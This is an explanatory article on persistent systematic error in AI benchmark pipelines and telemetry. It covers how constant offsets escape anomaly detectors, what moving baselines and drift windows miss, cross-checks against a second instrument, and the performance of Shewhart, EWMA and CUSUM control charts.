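# Detecting persistent systematic error in AI evaluation pipelines and telemetry

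## Systematic error and the path of an AI measurement

Systematic error, or bias, is the part of a measurement's error that has the same cause and the same direction every time. Averaging more readings does not shrink it. If a bathroom scale adds two kilograms to every reading, weighing someone ten times gives consistent results, but their average is still two kilograms too high.

In an AI evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks and a program reports the share the model got right. Telemetry is the stream of records that a running system automatically sends about its own behaviour, such as how long requests take and how many fail. Both kinds of measurement pass through a lot of software before anyone sees a number, and a mistake in that software can shift every reading by the same amount. Teams tend to monitor these numbers for spikes and trends, which won't reveal an error that has been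 constant since the first day.

### Bias, noise and time

Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, defines error as the measured value minus the true value. Since the true value is generally unknown, so is the error. A simple model splits it in two:

reading = true value + bias + noise

Noise is random error, which varies from reading to reading and averages towards zero. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, models a measurement without bias as the true value plus a random term whose expected value is zero. Bias is the error that remains after the noise has averaged out. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and notes that its causes can be known or unknown.

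Bias can change over time, and how it changes largely determines how hard it is to notice. Suppose a team measures the same model every week, with noise of about 2 points. An offset present from the first reading might lower every score the team has ever recorded by 8 points. A step begins later and stays. For example, the scores might be right for twenty weeks, until someone updates the code that extracts answers and every score from then on is 8 points low. A slow drift might lower the scores by another 0.2 points each week, which adds up to 8 points after forty weeks, though each week's loss is much smaller than the noise.

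*Drift*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, defines drift as a slow change in the response of a gauge and warns that it rarely continues at the same rate and in the same direction for long.

### From the task to the log

An evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and its reported score. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, has one of the simpler pipelines, but even its setup varies. Epoch AI runs benchmarks independently, and its *why benchmarking is hard* compares four code libraries that administer the test. Each library uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's word choices are, range from 0 to 1. Every stage of a pipeline has at least one place where a lasting fault can occur.

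An AI measurement starts with the task. For an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, the task includes the computer environment it works in. A bug there can make the task impossible, so that every model fails it on every run. Errors in the task can also inflate scores. Agents with web access sometimes find the original dataset, or sites that host parts of the problem, so evaluators have to keep adding to a list of blocked sites. If they stopped, scores could drift upwards as more copies appeared.

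Next comes the answer key. A wrong entry rejects the right answer each time a model gives it.

The prompt tells the model what to do and in what form to reply. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares five prompt wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The fifth lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off early. Messing excluded it from the main analysis. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance in the final score from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator who had used only the fifth wording would have had no other score for comparison, and might well have attributed the low score to the model's ability.

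The harness is the software that gives the model tasks, runs its tools and collects its answers. Anthropic describes a fault in how harnesses allocate memory. Each run gets a guaranteed amount and a hard limit at which the system kills it. If the two are equal, a momentary spike can end a run that would have succeeded. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses a setup that permits brief overruns, so a team that enforced the limits strictly could get lower scores for the same model. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness itself made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

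Systematic error can also come from the serving system, the machines and software that run the model, which often belong to another company. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers, some providers cut responses off at a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, did not correctly pass the requested reasoning effort to Amazon Bedrock, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone testing only at high effort would probably have missed the error, because the score would have looked ordinary.

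The grader marks each answer. For GPQA Diamond, it is usually a text pattern that matches the chosen letter, and if the pattern misses a valid way of writing the letter, it will miss it every time. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error from bias in a model's labels. Ambiguous texts and randomly sampled outputs cause random error, whereas a model that consistently scores higher than human annotators adds bias. The guide warns that label errors can distort later analyses even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high.

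An average score depends on which results are included. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the missing 23, and leaving out the same 23 each time would repeat the same error. Evaluators must also decide how to treat failed requests. In its provider comparison, Epoch AI deliberately counted them as wrong answers after up to three retries, which substantially lowered the scores of providers that often refused requests for exceeding a rate limit. It normally clears such errors before producing the scores on its public benchmarking hub.

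The log comes last and stores the score with a date, a model name and a list of settings. A log that copies the settings from the request would have recorded "high effort" for every affected Bedrock run, so anyone who later used it to investigate would have started with the wrong setting.

Epoch AI notes that many of these choices make little difference alone but can add up over the whole pipeline. Their effects can also cancel out. For example, a lenient grader may offset the error from a faulty answer key, and fixing only one of them then makes the score less accurate.

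Telemetry follows a similar path. Code inside the system records events, another program may keep only a sample of the records, a database stores those that are kept, and a dashboard averages them. If a timer starts only after a security check that always takes 200 milliseconds, every response time in the log is 200 milliseconds too short. If it starts only after requests have left a queue, the error grows with the queue and is largest when the system is busiest. A counter that skips requests rejected before they enter the system will consistently report too low a failure rate.

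### Forty runs and the same eight points

Suppose a model can solve 80% of the questions in a large pool, and evaluators draw 500 of them for a test. One answer key in ten is wrong and rejects the right answer. For simplicity, assume that the wrong keys fall evenly on easy and hard questions, and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. The expected score is 80% × 90% = 72%.

The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score, is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or about 2 points. If the evaluators run the test forty times, with 500 new questions each time, the standard error of the average falls by a factor of √40, to about 0.3 points.

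| | One run | Average of forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 72% | 72% |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 95% interval around the expected score | 68.1% to 75.9% | 71.4% to 72.6% |
| Offset from the true 80% | −8 points | −8 points |
| Typical total error (root mean square) | 8.2 points | 8.0 points |

Forty times the work has reduced the total error by about 3%. It has also produced a much narrower interval around the wrong number, which is arguably worse than no interval because readers will take the narrowness as a reason to trust the number.

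Metrologists distinguish trueness from precision. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* describes trueness as a method's ability to give a true result and precision as its ability to replicate a result. JCGM's *measurement trueness* entry bases trueness on the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements, so it depends only on systematic error. NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization* expresses precision, the spread of repeated measurements, as a standard deviation. The forty-run average has excellent precision and poor trueness. Calling either quality "accuracy" can cause confusion in AI, where the word usually means the share of answers marked correct.

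The harm from the offset depends on how the score is used. Wrong keys lower each model's score by a tenth of its true value, so a model that solves 70% scores 63%, and a perfect one scores 90%. The ranking of models stays the same, though the gaps between them shrink slightly. The offset does more harm when the score is compared with a fixed threshold. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 75%, a model that solves 80% would score 72% and would not get the safeguards it needs.

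The fresh questions in the example matter because forty reruns on the same 500 questions would average out only the randomness in the model's answers. Error from the choice of questions would stay the same from run to run and behave like an offset. More generally, repetition averages out only errors that vary between runs. Messing points out that several benchmarks publish intervals based on reruns of a fixed set of tasks, and advises readers to treat those intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals separate four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlap for all sixteen pairs.

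Messing also demonstrates the narrowing interval on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Three model graders scored each of 4,676 matches under five prompts. An interval computed from a single grader and prompt should contain the average over all fifteen combinations 95% of the time. With 100 matches, it came reasonably close to that rate. With 2,000 matches, it contained the average only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around one combination's result. The fifteen-way average could also be wrong, since it would include any bias common to all three graders. Messing says that determining whether graders are correct requires outside data.

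A gap between two organisations' scores can persist in the same way. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 16 runs and got 55% ± 3 percentage points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature. A hundred more runs would have made Epoch AI's estimate of about 55% more precise, but would not have shown which pipeline was closer to the intended measurement.

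### Anomaly detectors and real changes

An anomaly detector is a program that computes a baseline, the level it treats as normal, from past readings and flags new readings that depart from it. The control chart is an old and simple form. Minitab's *What is measurement stability?* explains that points within the chart's limits indicate that a process has not changed, and points outside them indicate that it has. For the 500-question test, a detector might take 72% as its baseline and flag any score more than three 2-point standard errors away, below 66% or above 78%. The offset is already part of this baseline, so the detector would not flag it. It would probably flag the new score after someone corrected the answer key and the score rose to about 80%.

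An alarm also doesn't show what has changed. The equation adds the true value and the bias together, so a fall of 8 points in either one produces the same reading. A developer may have released a worse version of the model, which lowers the true value, or a provider may have begun to cut the model's answers short, which changes the bias. JCGM's *instrumental drift* entry attributes drift to changes in the instrument's own properties, not to a change in the quantity being measured.

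With AI systems it can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the measurement or in the system being measured. Suppose the provider's shorter answers also reach paying customers. The lower score is a measurement fault for a team that wants to know what the model itself can do, but it is correct for a team that monitors the service its customers receive, because that service has become worse. Each team has to decide what its score is supposed to measure before it can call anything an error.

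Measuring a stable object helps to tell the cases apart. Minitab gives the example of an engineer who measures the same master colour sample every shift. The sample stays the same, so a lasting change in its readings suggests that the instrument has changed. But if the instrument was already wrong on the first shift, steady readings will not reveal the error unless the engineer also knows the sample's true colour.

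## Why a constant offset cannot be seen from the measurements alone

The engineer with the master colour sample needs to know the sample's true colour because no analysis of the readings can reveal it. One line of algebra proves this for most anomaly detectors, and a slightly longer argument proves it for any statistical test that uses only the readings.

### The proof

Let B be a detector's baseline, an average of past readings, and x the newest reading. The detector raises an alarm if the gap x − B exceeds a set limit, often three times the standard deviation of the noise (written σ, or sigma). Now add a constant c to every reading, past and present. The average of the past readings also rises by c, so the new gap is

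(x + c) − (B + c) = x − B

The constant c cancels whatever its size, so the detector raises alarms on exactly the same readings as it would without the offset. If nothing else is wrong, the chance of an alarm equals the false-alarm rate, which is about 0.27% per reading for a 3σ limit, normally distributed noise and a well-established baseline. The average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm, is then about 370.

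The proof requires the offset to be present in every reading, including those that formed the baseline, and to leave the noise unchanged. The baseline must rise by c when every reading does, as an average, median or percentile would. The alarm limit must also not depend on the level of the readings, so a limit of 3σ qualifies but "5% below the baseline" does not.

An offset can break an assumption and still go undetected. Datadog's *Anomaly Monitor*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring service, gives an example in which someone adds 1,000 to every reading of a metric that contains a sudden change of level. One of the company's algorithms, called robust, flags the change with or without the offset. Another, called agile, becomes less sensitive with the offset and flags the change only in the original data. Neither algorithm flags the offset itself.

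The faulty answer key from the earlier example also breaks an assumption, because its effect depends on the true score and it slightly changes the noise. It still can't be detected from the scores. The model in that example has a 72% chance of being marked correct on each fresh question, and so does a weaker model that solves 72% of questions and is marked with a perfect key. The number of answers marked correct out of 500 has the same probability distribution for both models, so any test that uses only the scores, whether it calculates an average, a spread or a trend, will raise an alarm equally often for both.

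*Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) notes that its proposed charts give no signal when a process is already faulty at the start, unless a larger shift comes later.

### Impossible readings

An offset can be detected from the measurements alone if it produces an impossible reading. If a program counts some successes twice, a model that solves 95% of the tasks might score 103%, which is clearly wrong. The same double counting would turn a true 70% into a plausible 76%. A hard limit therefore reveals an offset only when the true value is close enough to the limit, and not at all if the dashboard caps scores at 100% without a warning.

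Other constraints work similarly. Passes, failures and crashed runs should add up to the number of tasks, and a response can't arrive before its request. Counting requests before they enter the system would reveal the error in the counter that skips rejected requests, because the two totals would disagree.

In 2011, physicists at OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso massif in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 km away, arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. In theory, the neutrinos' mass should make their speed at these energies differ from that of light by less than one part in 10¹⁹. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) corrects for faults in the timing equipment and reports an arrival-time difference of 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty. The analysis used 15,223 neutrino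 events, but ten times as many would not have exposed the original error.

Evaluators rarely have such a precise expectation for an AI benchmark score. Almost any score between chance and 100% is plausible for a new model, so an 8-point offset can easily go unnoticed.

### Moving baselines

A fault that begins after monitoring has started produces a gap between the measurements and the baseline. But if the baseline keeps updating, the gap closes even if no one fixes the fault.

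Many detectors move the baseline by a fixed fraction a of each new gap:

new baseline = old baseline + a × gap

This is simple exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) interprets a as the fraction of each forecast error that comes from an unexpected change in level rather than a one-time event. The average age of the data in the baseline is 1/a readings, so with a = 0.1 the baseline lags about ten readings behind a turning point.

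Suppose the level suddenly changes by d, and ignore the noise for a moment. The first reading after the step has a gap of d. The baseline then moves by a × d, which leaves d(1 − a). Each further reading shrinks the gap by the same factor, so after k readings it is

d(1 − a)^k

With each reading, drift adds s to the gap and the baseline removes a fraction a of it. The gap stops growing when it reaches s/a, because the two amounts are then equal.

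The weekly test described earlier has noise of about 2 points, so its 8-point step is 4σ and its drift of 0.2 points a week is 0.1σ a week. The table gives the gap in each case, in units of σ, for a moving baseline with a = 0.1 and for a baseline fixed at the original level.

| Reading after the fault begins | Step, moving baseline | Step, fixed baseline | Drift, moving baseline | Drift, fixed baseline |
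|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4th | 2.92 | 4.00 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 10th | 1.55 | 4.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 40th | 0.07 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4.00 |
| 100th | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Once the baseline includes three readings from after the step, the gap caused by the step is already below a 3σ limit. The drift never produces a gap larger than 1σ, even though the scores fall by 10σ (20 points) over 100 weeks.

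With noise, the detector does somewhat better than the table suggests. After a 4σ step, it has about a 98% chance of raising at least one alarm in the first three readings. The problem is that the alarms then stop and the fault appears to have gone away. After a 2σ step, the detector has slightly under a 50% chance of raising any alarm in the first ten readings, and by then most of the gap has closed.

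The drift raises the chance of an alarm from 0.27% to about 2.3% per reading, or roughly two alarms in 100 weeks. Each would probably be followed by a normal reading, so a busy team could reasonably dismiss both as noise. With the fixed baseline, almost every reading after week 50 would raise an alarm.

The gap between forecasts and readings doesn't always close completely. In *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002) calculate "forecast recovery", the way forecasts catch up with a disturbance, for processes in which each reading depends partly on the one before. After a 1σ step in a strongly correlated process (coefficient 0.95), the expected gap falls to 0.05σ at the next reading and stays there. With a coefficient of 0.475, it stays at 0.53σ. These forecasts include a fixed constant from before the step, so they never fully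 reach the new level. Cumulative-sum charts can use the remaining gap because they add up small gaps over time.

### Fast and slow adaptation

Makers of monitoring tools acknowledge the trade-off in their documentation. Amazon's CloudWatch learns a band of expected values from up to two weeks of data and, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, retrains when the values change gradually or suddenly. Customers can choose fast, normal or slow adaptation. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* explains that faster adaptation follows shifting workloads sooner but is more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal.

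Datadog leaves a similar choice to its customers. It recommends the agile algorithm for metrics that people expect to shift, and the robust one for metrics that should be stable. In one of its examples, a metric departs from its usual level for an hour. The agile algorithm soon treats the new level as normal, then flags the return to the correct level as an anomaly. If an AI team repaired a faulty grader, the same kind of algorithm could flag the corrected scores.

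Some tools use a reading to help set the range they judge it against. Elementary, which makes data monitoring software, describes a fault that lasts from Monday to Wednesday. The tool flags Monday's value, but that value then shifts and widens the expected range for Tuesday, and by Wednesday the fault has widened the range further. The customer gets only one alert. A setting that excludes the days under test from the calculation prevents this, but it is off by default.

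Microsoft calculates the limits for its "dynamic thresholds" from the last ten days of data and warns that "slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert." Long outages used to distort these limits too. Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) announced that the software would detect prolonged outages and exclude them from the training data. This helps when a service has visibly failed, but a score that has settled 8 points too low doesn't look much like an outage.

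These descriptions of how the products should behave give no detection rates. They are good evidence that adaptation can hide lasting faults, since a vendor has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. How often adaptation hides a fault depends on the settings and the noise.

There is still a good case for adaptation. Datadog gives the example of a growing website where logins increase every day, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Petri's *Azure Monitor Adds Dynamic Thresholds to Detect Log Anomalies Without Manual Limits* reports Microsoft's argument that fixed limits either raise too many false alarms during normal fluctuations or miss genuine problems. Similarly, if a team replaced its AI model with one that scored 8 points higher, a fixed baseline with a 3σ limit would raise an alarm on about 84% of later runs until someone reset it, and people tend to stop reading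 alarms when that many are pointless.

Resetting a fixed baseline by hand before anyone has established why the level changed may make a fault part of the new normal level immediately. An automatic baseline would have taken a few weeks to absorb the same fault.

### Drift that escapes comparison

Many detectors compare two batches of data, a reference window and a current window. The reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide along behind the current window. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of large-scale e-commerce data, uses a sliding reference for one dataset and a fixed reference for another.

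Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes such detectors miss. They assume unlimited data, so that noise plays no part, and a perfect measure of the difference between two windows. Even then, a detector misses a change if the mix of data, averaged over each window, is the same in every pair of windows it compares. What can escape depends on the reference:

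- With a sliding reference of the same length as the current window, the detector misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window length.
- A fixed reference misses a similar repeating pattern, provided that its average matches the average in the reference period.
- A growing reference misses changes within the initial reference period if the data then stay constant at that period's average.

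If a provider switched every weekend to a cheaper configuration that gives worse answers, a monitor that compares each week with the week before would find the same average every time. Detectors that process data in chunks can also miss a change that happens entirely within one chunk.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. The results matched the predictions with one exception. For a periodic stream, the sliding detector and a fixed detector with a reference window of 100 points found no convincing evidence of change, while the growing detectors found it clearly. This suggests running different kinds of detector together, because a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. Searching for any change within a single window also avoids the weakness.

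The blind spot can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in water networks, where demand follows a weekly cycle. Their method flagged the weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it was largely unaffected by the cycle and mainly flagged the leak.

A steady drift is not on the list, because with unlimited data even a tiny difference between windows is detectable. In practice, detection depends on the length of the windows. With the drift of 0.1σ per reading, the averages of two adjacent sliding windows of ten readings each differ by 1σ. The standard error of that difference is about 0.45σ, so the evidence is weak. With fifty readings in each window, the difference is 5σ and the standard error is 0.2σ, so the evidence is overwhelming, but a weekly test would need almost two years to fill those windows. Long windows can also miss rapid changes, as *Learner-based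 Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes, while short ones suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

Even a detector that caught every drift would miss a constant offset. Hinder and colleagues define drift as a difference between the data at two times, and an offset present throughout creates no such difference.

### A second instrument

Finding a constant offset takes information from outside the readings. The most direct kind is a reference value, a value that someone has established independently of the pipeline. Another option is to measure the same thing with a second instrument. Suppose two pipelines test the same model, with biases b₁ and b₂. After averaging away the noise, the difference between their scores is

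(true value + b₁) − (true value + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

Subtracting one pipeline's score from another's cancels the true value and any bias the pipelines share. The gap of about 10 points between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could come from biases of +10 and 0, 0 and −10, or −5 and −15. If both organisations used the same answer key, any mistakes in it would lower both scores, and the comparison wouldn't show them.

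Adding pipelines doesn't reveal a constant offset, because ten pipelines give ten average scores but there are eleven unknowns: ten biases and the true value. One reference value supplies the missing equation, but the correction applies to other tasks only if the pipeline has the same bias on them.

The OPERA fault shows how a second instrument can expose a constant offset. Another detector, LVD, was about 160 metres away in the same underground laboratory, and occasionally a muon, a particle produced by cosmic rays, passed through both. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compares the two detectors' timestamps for 306 such events between 2007 and 2012. From August 2008 to December 2011, the difference was shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds compared with the periods before and after.

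The neutrino data were collected in 2009, 2010 and 2011, all while the fault was present. A check that compared the 2011 data with the 2009 data would have found nothing unusual. The muon records began before the fault and continued after its repair, so the constant offset appeared in them as a shift that began with the fault and ended with the repair.

Agafonova and colleagues left one constant delay in LVD uncorrected, because it could not affect how the difference between LVD's and OPERA's times changed. Their method could show when that difference changed and by how much, but not whether either detector's time was correct. To decide which detector had shifted, they checked that LVD's three internal clocks had stayed in step with one another. But all three took their time from one master clock, so an error in that clock would have shifted them together, and the check would have missed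 it. The independent evidence came from a direct inspection of OPERA's timing system. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) gives the most probable cause as a faulty connection in the optical fibre that carried the GPS signal to OPERA's master clock.

### Rankings and thresholds

The same 73-nanosecond error would have done little harm to OPERA's main work. To recognise neutrinos from CERN, the physicists checked whether they arrived in time with a proton pulse that lasted 10.5 microseconds, over a hundred times longer than the error. One could defend AI benchmarks in a similar way, since people often use them to compare models, and an offset that is the same for every model cancels when they subtract one score from another.

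A constant offset doesn't change how models rank if they all go through the same pipeline and the fault affects them equally. Errors in the answer key that lower every expected score by the same proportion also preserve the order, but they shrink the gaps between models, so chance is more likely to produce a wrong ranking. Suppose one model solves 80% of the questions and another 75%, and each takes a test of 500 fresh questions. Chance puts them in the wrong order about 3% of the time with a perfect answer key, and about 6% of the time if one in ten of the key's answers is wrong.

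Many faults don't affect models equally. A provider that cuts off long answers will lower the score of a model that reasons at length more than that of one that replies briefly. In Epoch AI's comparison, the choice of harness also mattered more for Kimi K2 Thinking than for GPT-5. When a fault affects models differently, part of the error remains after subtracting one model's score from another's, and it can change the ranking.

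The offset also does not cancel when the scores come from different pipelines, or from before and after a repair. If a developer tests last year's model with the faulty key and this year's with a corrected one, two equally good models will appear 8 points apart. Comparisons between models and human experts have the same problem if different people marked the human answers with a better key.

Even when a ranking is correct, claims about the size of an improvement may be wrong. A model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy has halved its errors. With the faulty answer key, its score rises from 72% to 81%, so its errors appear to fall by only about a third.

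Comparing a score with a fixed threshold doesn't cancel the offset, because the offset shifts the score but not the threshold. In the earlier example of a developer with a 75% threshold for extra safeguards, a model that solves 80% would wrongly score below the threshold in about 0.3% of tests with a perfect answer key, and in about 93% with the faulty one. If the developer averages forty tests with the faulty key, the decision is wrong practically every time.

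## Control charts for steps and slow drifts

Engineers use control charts to detect faults that begin after monitoring has started. They can do this from the readings alone, provided that the baseline stays fixed. The charts differ mainly in how much past data they use, which largely determines how soon they detect a small, lasting fault.

### Three charts

Every chart needs a target, the control-chart term for a baseline, and σ, the standard deviation of the noise. It expresses each reading x_t as a distance from the target in units of σ:

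z_t = (x_t − target) / σ

The Shewhart chart is named after Walter Shewhart, who invented control charts at Bell Labs in the 1920s. It tests each reading without using earlier ones and raises an alarm if z_t is above 3 or below −3.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths the readings first:

E_t = λ z_t + (1 − λ) E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0

With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. Smoothing cancels much of the noise, so the chart can use tighter limits:

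± L √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] )

With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits start at ±0.59σ and soon settle at ±0.98σ. Detectors with moving baselines use the same smoothing formula to update the baseline. An EWMA chart instead compares the smoothed readings with a fixed target, so they stay outside the limits after a lasting 2σ step.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the distances:

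C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0

The chart raises an alarm when C_t exceeds h. Subtracting k at each step makes the sum tend to fall when nothing has changed, and the formula keeps it from dropping below zero. The usual k is half the shift the team wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of 1σ. A common choice for h is 5. This sum detects rises, and a second sum with −z_t in place of z_t detects falls.

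*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, applies the charts to fifteen simulated readings with a target of 50 and a σ of 5. From the eighth reading on, the true mean is about 56.6, a shift of 1.3σ.

| Reading | Value | z | C (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
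| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The first reading would make the sum −2.46, so the formula sets it to zero. The high fourth reading raises the sum to 2.13, but the next three bring it almost back to zero. It then rises with every reading from the eighth on and passes 5 at the twelfth. The EWMA chart raises an alarm at the tenth reading. The Shewhart chart raises none, because its limits are 35 and 65 and the highest of the fifteen readings is 60.7.

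The CUSUM also estimates the new level as target + σ(k + C/N), where N is the number of readings since the sum was last zero. Here that is 50 + 5 × (0.5 + 5.91/11), or about 55.2. The estimate is too low partly because six of the eleven readings came before the shift.

### Average run lengths

A single series may be lucky or unlucky, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length. With no shift it should be long, because every alarm is false. After a shift it should be short. The textbook gives these figures for independent, normally distributed noise and a shift that is present from the first monitored reading:

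| Shift | Shewhart, 3σ limits | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

After a 1σ shift, each reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a Shewhart limit, however many slightly high readings came before it. The chart therefore has a 10% chance of raising no alarm in the first 100 readings. In the CUSUM, the same shift adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum per reading, so the sum takes about ten readings to reach 5. Noise moves the sum up and down, but partly cancels out.

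Accumulating readings slightly slows the response to large shifts. Starting from zero, the sum can pass 5 in one step only if a reading is more than 5.5σ from the target. It therefore usually takes two readings to detect a 4σ shift, which the Shewhart chart usually detects on the first. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, shows that the Shewhart chart becomes faster at shifts somewhat above 2.5σ. Even then, it saves less than one reading on average, which seems a minor difference unless readings are far apart or the fault is dangerous.

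Engineers often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together to detect both small and large shifts quickly. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.4 is a compromise that takes, on average, 12.7 readings to detect a 1σ shift and 1.4 to detect a 4σ shift. Engineers can also add rules to the Shewhart chart, such as an alarm for a long run of readings on the same side of the target, but according to the textbook these greatly increase false alarms.

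A CUSUM can also start at h/2 instead of zero, which is useful just after a repair. If the repair has failed and a 1σ shift remains, the chart takes an average of 6.4 readings to detect it instead of 10.4. The average run length with no shift falls only from 465 readings to 430.

EWMA and CUSUM charts also detect small shifts sooner than Shewhart charts in short series. Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, compared charts for the ratio of two measurements over at most 30 inspections. In one typical case with a 5% shift, the Shewhart chart took an average of 27.4 inspections to detect the shift, the EWMA chart 19.6 and a standard CUSUM 18.8. Tran counted a series without an alarm as 31, so the Shewhart chart's high average means that it often missed the shift altogether. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using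 EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) reports that EWMA charts needed roughly 15–40% fewer inspections than a Shewhart chart for shifts of 1–5% in noisier settings, with almost no reduction for shifts of 10% or more.

### Slow drift

Under a steady drift, the distance from the target grows with every reading, so any chart with a fixed target will eventually raise an alarm. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991) calculated how long this takes in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*. Knoth reproduces their Shewhart results in *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* and their EWMA results in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. For a fair comparison, both kinds of chart have an average run length of 465 with no drift, which puts the Shewhart chart's limits at 3.069σ.

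The Shewhart chart takes an average of 96 readings to detect a drift of 0.01σ per reading, and an EWMA chart with λ = 0.133 takes 54. At 0.1σ per reading, the averages are 19 and 13. At 1σ per reading, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster.

The weekly test described earlier drifts by 0.1σ, or 0.2 points, a week. The Shewhart chart would signal after about 19 weeks, when the score had fallen by 3.8 points, and the EWMA chart after about 13 weeks, when it had fallen by 2.6 points.

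CUSUM and EWMA charts perform about equally well on drift. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* includes results for one-sided charts that run for an average of about 1,730 readings before a false alarm. To detect a drift of 0.01σ per reading, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 takes 57 readings on average, and the best of the EWMA charts takes 56. A small k works better for very slow drifts. With k = 0.75, the CUSUM takes 69 readings to detect the same drift.

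### Errors in the target

All these figures assume that the team knows the target and σ exactly. In practice, the team usually estimates them from a starting period, and an error in the target acts as a small permanent shift. With 16 starting readings, the standard error of their average is σ/√16, or 0.25σ. If the target were too low by that amount, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 139 readings (JMP's average run length for a 0.25σ shift) instead of every 465. It would also take 17 readings instead of 10 to detect a real fall of 1σ, because the fall would look like 0.75σ.

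In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated CUSUM charts with a target and σ estimated from 50 or 500 fault-free readings. They set each chart to average 100 readings between false alarms and repeated the process 1,000 times. Only about half of the charts reached that average. When the estimates came from 50 readings, more than a fifth of the charts averaged fewer than 50 readings between false alarms.

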